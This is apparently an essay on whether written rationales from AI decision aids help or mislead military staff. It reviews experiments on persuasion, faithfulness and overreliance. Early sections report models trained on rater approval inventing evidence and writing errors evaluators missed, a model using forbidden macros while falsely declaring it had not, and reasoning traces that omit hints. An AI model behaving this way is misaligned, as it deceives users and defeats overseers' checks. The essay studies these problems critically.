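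| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; predicted preferences of users of a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks themselves. The evaluators' total error rate, which counts mistakes about both right and wrong answers, rose in all three cases. On the programs, it went from 31.3% to 45.7%. So even if the evaluators accepted more correct answers, that didn't make up for the wrong ones they accepted. The students tried no less hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and running slightly more tests.

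After training, the models' errors were harder to see. Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterward its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and passed every test the students came up with.

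These were small models, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. For the programs, Wen and colleagues also based the reward on only the two simplest tests, a crude stand-in for what a hurried person would check. Still, the result depended on what the training rewarded. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

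Developers can reward correct answers when a computer can check them, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Advice on where to cross a river has no established correct answer to check against, so training for that kind of advice has to rely more on raters' opinions, and the raters may know less about river crossings than the brigade's engineers do.

A much stronger model has since produced something similar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. This is a single transcript, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is, but a grader who checked only for that line would have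 passed the work.

### Whether the reasons report what produced the answer

A rationale can be wrong about how the model reached its answer, as well as about the river. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what produced the answer. Nobody can judge this from the text alone, so researchers usually add something to the question that might influence the answer, check whether the answer changes, and look for any mention of the addition in the reasons.

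In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models chose (A) more often on new questions, and in their written reasoning they justified it on other grounds without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a related test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. As Bergmann describes it, each multiple-choice question came with a hint about the answer. In many of the tests, the models' written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had evidently used it.

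Prompts written in a headquarters often contain hints. An officer might type "the colonel likes the northern crossing, but give me your assessment." If that remark sways the model toward the northern crossing but the rationale covers only riverbanks and roads, the rationale is unfaithful, even if its description of them is accurate.

Measurements of faithfulness from 2026 vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Because the range is so wide, a staff can't assume much about its own aid from results for language models in general.

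Other researchers damage one step of a trace and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't rely on that step. In one such test, which *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites, steps stopped affecting the answer 70% to 85% of the way through the trace, though the later steps still read like reasoning. These tests measure something different from the hint tests, because a model could rely on every step it writes and still leave out the hint that prompted its reasoning.

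Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve this problem, although it helped in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Such training puts no pressure on the stated reasons to match what produced the answer, so a developer could end up with an aid that gives better advice but explains it less faithfully.

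The written reasoning of the strongest models may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December statement from the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve a problem internally may write down much less of its work than one that has to work through the problem in writing.

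### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers have therefore tried to read the lists of numbers inside the model directly. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy takes one of these lists and describes it in English. The other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild from must contain much of the same information.

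Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that instead of the tool, and a second method supported this. The model's answer was correct in this case, but a logistics officer who asked a model for a fuel figure from the planning software could likewise get the model's own estimate without knowing it.

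The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text the model was reading at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. A description might correctly identify a passage about a Korean dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. Researchers can catch that kind of error by checking the passage, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model was planning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the method takes too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript.

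Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the scoring itself, arguing that a description can contain enough information to identify the right list of numbers and still misdescribe what those numbers do. Similarly, soldiers told to meet at the burned-out tank by the mill would find the place even if the wreck was a tractor. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection with an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The training started from implausible descriptions, and the finished system rebuilt the numbers almost as accurately as the normal version did, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

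The tools are still useful to specialists. In one test, an automated investigator had to find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving easier than explaining a model completely, and that Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools also don't yet give a commander a dependable second account of why an aid recommended Site B.

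### When an unfaithful reason is still a good one

A commander may not need to know how the model arrived at its recommendation. Staff can check its rationale the way mathematicians check a proof, line by line, without asking how the author thought of it. Suppose a colonel's known preference pushed the model toward the northern crossing, but the reason it gives is that the southern bank is too steep for armored vehicles. An engineer can measure the bank, and if it is too steep, the argument is sound regardless of what led the model to make it.

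A faithful reason can also be a bad one. "Cross at Site B because a drone saw few defenders there nine hours ago" might be exactly what produced the recommendation, but a nine-hour-old sighting would still be a poor basis for sending a battalion across a river.

The evaluation group METR defended written reasoning on related grounds in a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* ("CoT" means chain of thought, another name for the trace). A trace can omit a hint and still reveal a lot about how a model tackled a problem, especially one it could not solve without writing out the steps. The progress Lindsey describes weakens this defense somewhat, because models can solve a growing number of problems without writing anything down.

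Faithfulness matters most for what the rationale leaves out. If the colonel's preference drove the recommendation, the model may have given only reasons that favor the northern crossing, and checking those reasons wouldn't reveal the omission. The staff can easily test for this by asking again without mentioning the colonel, or by saying that he prefers the south. If the recommendation changes, the staff has found an influence that was missing from the rationale. If it doesn't change, the colonel's preference probably wasn't decisive, though something else may have been.

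Some claims in the Site B paragraph are easier to check than others. Another drone pass could show whether the site is still lightly held. The intelligence section could search its reports for troops moving north, and if it found none, somebody would probably ask where the claim came from. Nobody on the staff can easily check what the enemy expects. The pictures were nine hours old, but someone would have to go back to the log to learn that, and the paragraph gives no reason to do so.

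## How a written reason changes what a reader believes

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul each saw only one of two questions about 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

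Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who ran the experiment, published the results in 1983 in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high guesses from dominating.)

Those two figures can't both be right. A break can come with an invasion or without one, so:

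P(break) = P(invasion and break) + P(break without invasion)

The last term can't be less than zero, so if the invasion and the break together have a 0.47% chance, the break must have a chance of at least 0.47%. The forecasters who read about Poland had an extra condition that could only make their outcome less likely, but they rated it more than three times as likely.

Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so the contradiction was between the groups, not within any one person's answers. The forum essay *Burdensome Details* points out that none of the forecasters could have corrected the error by comparing the statements. A commander who reads a recommendation with its rationale is in a similar position, because he never learns what he would have thought of the recommendation alone.

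### Why an added cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is, given its cause, than how likely both are together. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in diplomatic relations 40% of the time. The chance of both is only 0.4%, but people think of the 40% first, which raises their estimate.

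They tested whether the causal link was responsible. They asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When another version paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the share who thought the combination was more likely fell to 29%.

A stated motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. 23% ranked the option that he had killed an employee above the option that he was a drug addict. That share rose to 50% when the first option added that he had done it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't something the reader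 would have thought of. A language model can easily supply motives like this, such as the enemy's supposed wish to protect the rail bridge in the Site B paragraph.

A reason can also raise belief legitimately. If a patrol saw troops leave a site, that is evidence that the site is lightly held. But if the model estimated that the site is lightly held and only inferred from this that troops had left, the inference should not make the reader any surer of the estimate, even though the explanation may be worded the same way.

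Even when every step of a plan seems likely to succeed, the plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a crossing needs four things to go right and each has an independent 80% chance, the whole plan has a 41% chance of working. Someone who reads a smooth account of all four steps will probably be more optimistic than that.

### Explanations and confidence

Explaining a claim makes people more confident in it even when they have learned nothing new. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people who had to explain or imagine a possibility then thought it more likely to be true. Koehler argued that to explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, and that while doing so they search less for alternatives and read ambiguous evidence in the claim's favor.

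Those people made up their own explanations, but an officer with a decision aid receives one. His situation is closer to the experiments in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023). Tešić and Hahn gave 130 people five claims, such as that the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines. Half the participants also read a few sentences explaining how each claim could be true, for example that the uninfected stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 70% with the explanation and 59% without.

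In a second experiment, with 52 people, the same claims came from a named speaker. Participants who read his explanation rated him more reliable (58% compared with 45%), and this higher rating accounted for most of the explanation's effect on their confidence in the claim. In a later experiment, explanations helped unreliable speakers more than reliable ones, so an aid with no track record may gain the most from printing reasons. However, these experiments didn't compare right claims with wrong ones, and raters in earlier research had judged the explanations good, so some of the added confidence may have been deserved.

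Confidence that survives a correction is harder to defend. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively, starting from 50%. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons, such as praise for the company's leadership. Some then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so they should have gone back to 50%. Their estimates stayed 1.3 points away from 50%, in the direction of the verdict, when they had seen the verdict alone, and 4.2 points away when they had also seen the reasons.

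The difference was about as large when participants knew before reading that the verdict was irrelevant. It shrank to less than one point, too little to distinguish from chance, when the researchers replaced the praise or criticism with neutral text. Three points is a small shift, but the paragraphs were generic and the companies imaginary. If a headquarters discovers that a drone report came from the wrong site, the staff can remove the number from their estimate more easily than they can discard the impression of a weak enemy they formed from the written rationale.

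### Feeling informed by an empty reason

A clear explanation can also make readers feel that they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step account of how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. An officer who has read why the reserve should move may have the same illusion, and might discover it only when asked to brief the plan without the written explanation.

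Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe a famous experiment on bad reasons in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. They had someone ask 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier to let them go first. Some heard only the request, some heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
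|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 9 of 15 agreed | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Large favor | 6 of 25 agreed | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

Popular accounts usually give only the first row, in which the empty reason worked as well as the real one. When the favor was large (the person asking had more pages to copy), the empty reason had no effect. The groups were also so small that the result would have looked quite different if three fewer people had agreed in the group that heard the empty reason for a small favor.

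Folkes repeated the copier requests twice in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) and couldn't reproduce the result either time. The content of the reason also mattered, since people agreed less often when the person asking said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt sick. The copier studies are therefore not good evidence that a commander will approve a strike whatever reason is given.

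Results with software are just as mixed. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), gave 30 people a program that recommended food. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, though groups of ten are too small to settle much. By contrast, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found that fewer people followed a machine's advice on whether a song had won or lost at Eurovision when it came with plausible but bogus explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust, and random explanations lowered it for a classifier of middling accuracy.

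Many of those explanations were poor, and readers could often tell. A current language model rarely gives an empty reason like "because I have to make copies." Its reasons are specific and relevant, and readers look for those qualities when they pay attention.

### When good reasons are a sign of a right answer

Judging an answer by the reasons given for it is often sensible. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) had people answer 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed funds do better than passive ones after fees, and record their reasoning. Other people who had already answered the same questions listened to the recordings and could then change their answers. The speakers earned more if their listeners got the answer right, so they had no motive to mislead.

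When the speaker was right and the listener wrong, 42.8% of listeners switched after learning only the speaker's answer, and 55.8% switched after also hearing the reasons. When the speaker was wrong and the listener right, 23.1% switched without reasons and 22.9% with them. Reasons thus helped right answers spread but made almost no difference to the spread of wrong ones. In a 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues describe the gain in average accuracy more cautiously than they did in 2024.

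Listeners could use the reasons to judge an answer because people who were wrong gave worse ones. In the disagreements, 55.8% of listeners who heard a right answer heard a sound argument for it, compared with 4.7% of those who heard a wrong answer. Explanations of right answers were also more detailed and better organized, which accounted for about 60% of the gap in how much reasons helped. Most of the effect remained when listeners read a transcript, so it didn't depend mainly on a hesitant voice. Giving listeners the speaker's confidence as a number made no significant difference.

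A commander who questions a major about the northern approach relies on the same pattern. Graeber and colleagues warn that it may weaken or even reverse when people are trying to persuade, and give conspiracy theories as an example of false explanations that are often very rich. A language model trained on raters' approval is arguably closer to the persuader than to the honest colleague, because its training rewards reasons that people find convincing.

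### A model of the persuaded reader

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, turn this into a model of how a reader's belief changes. The reader starts with some belief in each possible answer. The aid recommends one of them and is right with a known probability. An ideal reader would use Bayes' rule, which sets how far evidence of a given reliability should move a belief. The reader in the model also uses Bayes' rule, but multiplies the weight of the recommended answer by an extra factor of exp(λq).

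Here q is how good the rationale seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is how easily good reasons sway him. If λ is zero, the multiplier is 1 and the rationale has no effect. The model is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after = odds before × strength of the recommendation × exp(λq)

Suppose an enemy command post is at one of five places, and an officer gives the farm a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An aid that is right 73% of the time recommends the farm. When the aid is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the four wrong places, so each has a probability of 27% ÷ 4, or 6.75%. The recommendation is therefore 0.73 ÷ 0.0675, or about 10.8, times as likely if the post is at the farm as if it is somewhere else. The officer's odds should rise to about 1.2 to 1, a 55% chance.

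Adding a rationale with q = 0.7 multiplies the odds of an officer with λ = 1 by exp(0.7), or about 2. His odds rise to 2.4 to 1, a 71% chance. He is treating an aid that is right 73% of the time as if it were right about 84% of the time. If his threshold for calling in a strike is 60%, he now calls one in, which he would not have done without the rationale.

The calculation is the same whether or not the post is at the farm. Khanna and colleagues assume that the average q is equal for right and wrong recommendations, because a language model generates its explanation from what it has observed, without information about whether its answer is true. Under this assumption, the explanation strengthens right and wrong advice alike. This fits their experiment, in which explanations helped medical students when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

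The assumption of equal quality is the weakest part of the argument. A language model has no direct access to the truth, but its writing can reflect how much information it was given. If it makes more mistakes and writes vaguer paragraphs when reports are thin, readers can still learn something from the quality of its reasons. Training on raters' approval can weaken that clue, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. How far q differs between right and wrong advice therefore depends on the aid. A developer could measure the difference by asking readers to rate rationales without telling them which recommendations were right.

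### Readiness to accept and discrimination

A rationale can change a reader's general readiness to accept advice, his discrimination, or both. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing how well people pick out a signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from noise. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

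d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader who accepts right advice and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

In a hypothetical example, a machine aid's recommendations are right 90 times in 100. When the aid shows only a number, an officer accepts 80% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. When it adds a written reason, he accepts 90% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones.

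| | Number only | With rationale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 72 | 81 | +9 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | 4 | 5.8 | +1.8 |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 | 1.28 − 0.20 = 1.08 | about 0 |

The officer distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice about as well as before. The rationale has only made him more willing to accept advice. The gap between his acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice falls from 40 percentage points to 32, but this doesn't by itself mean that his judgment has worsened, because the gap has to shrink as anyone approaches accepting everything. The measure d′ allows for this, provided that the bell curves fairly describe the reader's judgment.

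The rationale adds nine right acceptances and 1.8 wrong ones, a ratio of five to one. So it does net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than five times as bad as accepting a right one is good. The benefit of accepting a right one depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the staff would have found an equally good plan 20 minutes later, accepting the aid's plan saves only 20 minutes, and a strike on the wrong building is far more than five times as bad as a 20-minute delay. For a choice between two supply routes, the rationale might well do more good than harm.

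The break-even point also depends on the aid's accuracy. With the same acceptance rates and an aid that is right 70 times in 100, the rationale would lead readers to accept seven more right recommendations and 5.4 more wrong ones per 100. The rationale would do net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement scores can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they accept a machine's output. To detect this change, developers have to include many wrong recommendations in their tests, because ten are too few to estimate a rate like 58% precisely.

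The multiplier exp(λq) explains how readiness can rise while discrimination stays the same. Multiplying the odds by a fixed amount moves every recommendation, right or wrong, the same distance toward acceptance. If some rationales are more convincing than others for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the reader will also respond to noise, and his discrimination will fall. It will rise if right advice comes with better reasons. In the finance experiment, treating the switching rates as acceptance rates gives a d′ of about 0.55 without reasons and 0.89 with them. This comparison is rough because the people who received right advice had started from different answers than those who received wrong advice, but it shows the kind of improvement a rationale would need to produce to help a reader catch errors.

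### Why people check an accurate aid less

So far the officer's acceptance rates have stayed fixed while the aid's accuracy changed, but in practice people check an aid less as it gets better. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), a study of software that warns doctors about prescriptions, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so users become less able to detect its failures.

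Part of this is a reasonable response to the time checking takes. If a check takes 15 minutes and one recommendation in ten is wrong, an officer who checks everything will find an error about every two and a half hours. If one in 200 is wrong, he will find one about every 50 hours. Few headquarters would keep an officer on that job for long, and he would probably get worse at it, since almost everything he checked would be fine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also describes people who opened the information showing that the automation was wrong but didn't take it in, and followed the automation anyway.

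According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Staff in many headquarters work under these conditions in the early hours of the morning.

Less checking can cancel out an improvement in the aid. Suppose the invented aid, showing only a number, improves from 90 right recommendations in 100 to 95. If the officer still accepted 40% of the wrong ones, the number of accepted errors would fall from four to two. If he checked less and accepted 80% of them, it would stay at four. This effect has a limit, because an aid that is wrong once in 100 can cause at most one accepted error even if nobody checks it. Accepting advice more readily is also often right when the aid is more accurate than the person. *Beyond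 AI advice* found that doing so helped in that case, and helped more when the person was good at telling right advice from wrong.

A rationale could make checking decline more steeply. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026), a medical review, argues that people put less effort into finding another interpretation when a recommendation is fluent and coherent. Koehler described the same effect with explanations produced by people rather than by a machine.

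The errors that remain in a very accurate aid are also unlikely to be spread randomly across cases. Many will come from situations unlike those in its training data, where a model can be just as confident as anywhere else. Such situations arise by chance in a hospital, but in a war an enemy who works out what the aid gets wrong can create more of them on purpose.

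## What experiments find when wrong advice comes with reasons

The officer who accepted 58% of wrong recommendations once they came with reasons was hypothetical, but several experiments have measured how real people respond.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five early studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people who got bad advice from an AI made worse decisions, on average, than they would have made alone, even when the advice came with an explanation. Explanations in that period were generally lists of rules or influential factors and did not read like a staff paper.

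### Medical students choosing drugs

Khanna and colleagues, who devised the exp(λq) model of the persuaded reader, ran the closest thing to a direct test comparing numbers with reasons. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 written cases each, for 3,855 decisions in all. Each case listed five possible drugs, one of them right. Students divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right drug.

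Each student saw advice in only one of four forms. It named either a single drug or GPT-4o's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and it came with or without a paragraph of medical reasons. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, while the students had scored about 62% on a warm-up test, so they generally had good grounds for following its advice.

When GPT-4o was right, students who saw only its advice ended with an average of 87.4 points on the right drug, and those who also saw reasons ended with 93.7, a gain of 6.3. The odds rose from about 7 to 1 to about 15 to 1, close to the doubling in the example of the command post at the farm. When GPT-4o was wrong, the averages were 14.3 points without reasons and 9.4 with them, a loss of 4.9. Khanna and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they measure how strongly students believed in the right drug, which differs slightly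 from how often they would have prescribed it.

Right advice was much more common than wrong advice, so the reasons helped on average:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

If the two effects stayed the same for other aids, reasons would raise average accuracy whenever the aid was right more than about 44% of the time, as any aid worth buying should be. Over 100 cases, the reasons added about 460 points and removed about 132, so they did net harm only if a lost point mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a gained one.

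Most of the damage from wrong advice came from the recommendation itself, though adding reasons made it worse. After a wrong recommendation, students who had initially favored the right drug had only 35.7 points left on it when the advice came without reasons, and 21.3 when it came with them. Even without reasons, the recommendation led many of these students to abandon a correct answer.

The same kind of paragraph helped students who had started with the wrong drug. When GPT-4o was right, these students ended with 88.4 points on the right drug if they saw reasons and 74.6 if they didn't. Reasons might therefore help commanders who are often wrong about a type of decision and hurt those who are usually right, but a commander is unlikely to know which group he is in.

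An exploratory analysis by Khanna and colleagues suggests the same. Capable students who were appropriately unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from reasons when the advice was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. At GPT-4o's accuracy, that is a net loss of about 0.7 points. Weaker, overconfident students had a net gain of 9.9 points. If this result holds, a headquarters that tested an aid on its average officers could conclude that reasons help, even though they make its most careful analysts perform worse.

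Reasons also made students slightly more certain when the advice was wrong, though they were already very sure without them. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0.2, for points spread evenly over all five drugs, to 1, for everything on one drug. Adding reasons to wrong advice raised the average from 0.840 to 0.886. That is roughly the difference between putting 91 and 94 points on one drug, with the rest on a single alternative.

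The participants were students answering exam questions, and everything they needed was on the page. An intelligence section can ask for another drone pass, which might catch an error that rereading would not. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so there are fewer cases where their reasons can do harm, but the experiment can't show how persuasive a current model is when it is wrong.

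### Probabilities with and without reasons

Khanna and colleagues tested whether probabilities would protect students from persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. A student who sees "70%" has at least some warning that the advice could be wrong. The average points on the right drug for each of the four forms of advice were as follows.

| Form of advice | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
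| Single answer | 89.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Single answer with reasons | 95.6 | 7.3 | 72.1 |
| Probabilities | 85.7 | 18.2 | 67.7 |
| Probabilities with reasons | 91.7 | 11.6 | 70.4 |

Adding reasons to wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points when the advice included probabilities and by 3.1 points when it was a single answer. The second drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Khanna and colleagues conclude that including probabilities increases the harm from reasons.

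The table supports a milder conclusion. Students who saw wrong advice with both probabilities and reasons still kept 11.6 points on the right drug, slightly more than the 10.4 kept by students who saw a single answer without reasons. Reasons removed more points in the probability groups because those groups started with more. The proportional losses were similar, at about 36% in the probability groups and 30% in the single-answer groups.

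The 3.5-point gap isn't firmly established either. The standard errors Khanna and colleagues report imply an uncertainty of about 3.2 points either way, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. Their tables also give different counts of the cases in which students in the probability groups saw wrong advice, 516 in one and 649 in another.

There is better evidence that reasons weakened the caution that probabilities had produced. Khanna and colleagues used how far each student moved his points to work out how accurate he must have taken GPT-4o to be, and any figure above 73% meant he had given the advice too much weight. When the advice was wrong, this happened in 63.5% of cases with probabilities alone and 76.2% with probabilities and reasons. For single answers, the rates were 75.8% without reasons and 77.0% with them. With reasons, students therefore gave wrong advice too much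 weight about as often when it included probabilities as when it was a single answer.

Some of the benefit attributed to the probabilities may have come from listing a second drug. When GPT-4o's first choice was wrong, its second was presumably sometimes right, so students who saw both choices also saw the correct answer. A warning of "a 90% chance of an uprising" offers no such alternative. A list of two crossing sites with a probability for each would be closer to what these students saw.

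The single answer with reasons scored highest, at 72.1 points, so anyone choosing a display by average score would pick it. But it also left students with the least belief in the right drug when GPT-4o was wrong.

### More reliance without better decisions

The U.S. Army's research laboratory led an experiment that varied how persuasive the reasons were meant to be. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online for two non-military tasks. Working from a short table of facts, half the participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course.

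All participants saw predictions by GPT-4o, which were right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, so that people would read it. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

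Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. The results did not fully support either prediction. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Those explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and readers may have noticed the attempt to persuade them.

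Neither accuracy nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy changed detectably in any group. The type of explanation had only a small effect on reliance, accounting for about 3% of the variation among participants.

It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly good AI more often and not do better. In a task with two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right answer, so:

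accuracy = s × (acceptance of right advice) + (1 − s) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

Here s is the share of predictions that are right. If s is 70%, accepting 3 percentage points more of the right predictions adds 2.1 correct decisions per 100, and accepting 7 points more of the wrong ones removes 2.1. So if extra reliance leaves accuracy unchanged, acceptance of wrong predictions must have risen more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones.

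Marusich and colleagues saw something like this when they analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. Without explanations, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. They had not planned this analysis, and they present it as exploratory. The experiment also can't rule out a small gain in accuracy. Still, the separate results fit the arithmetic, which makes them more believable than an isolated finding would be.

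The more persuasive explanations seem to have had other drawbacks. About 30% of the people who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation did better than GPT-4o alone, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, though a difference that size could be chance. People also took much longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation. Timing started only once the whole text was on the screen, so a watch officer would have to add the reading time.

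Immediate feedback made overreliance easier to correct in this experiment than it would be in a headquarters. Participants could learn to be wary after a few wrong predictions, whereas a commander who rejects a plan seldom finds out whether it would have worked. The explanations were also sincere, in that they argued for what GPT-4o had predicted. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deliberately deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. An enemy who managed to tamper with an aid would have little reason to keep its explanations sincere.

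Earlier work by members of the same team allows a rough comparison between reasons and numbers. On similar tasks, they found in 2021 that older, rule-based explanations didn't improve decisions over a prediction alone, and in 2024 that showing people how uncertain the prediction was improved them. The 2024 finding doesn't quite match the results from Wuhan, where probabilities without reasons didn't change average accuracy but helped when the advice was wrong.

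### Good proposals rejected

Prescriptions and exam results have right answers that someone can look up. Many staff decisions are closer to judging proposals. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied that task in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, working with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The study had 228 screeners make 3,002 decisions about whether 48 real submissions to a global health competition should advance.

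GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were community volunteers. Each worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation, or the same recommendation with written reasons. The study judged the quality of their decisions against ratings by independent experts.

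The team has published several versions of its results, and they differ on one point. In the 2025 version, screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. In the 2026 version, which Wright (2026) quotes at some length in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only bare recommendations improved decisions. The abstract of a November 2026 talk by a team member, posted by the seminar network TECHNIS, also reports an improvement from bare recommendations. The latest analysis is the better guide, and it shows that adding reasons removed the benefit of the recommendation. In both versions, reasons made people follow the AI more but didn't make their decisions any better than a bare recommendation did.

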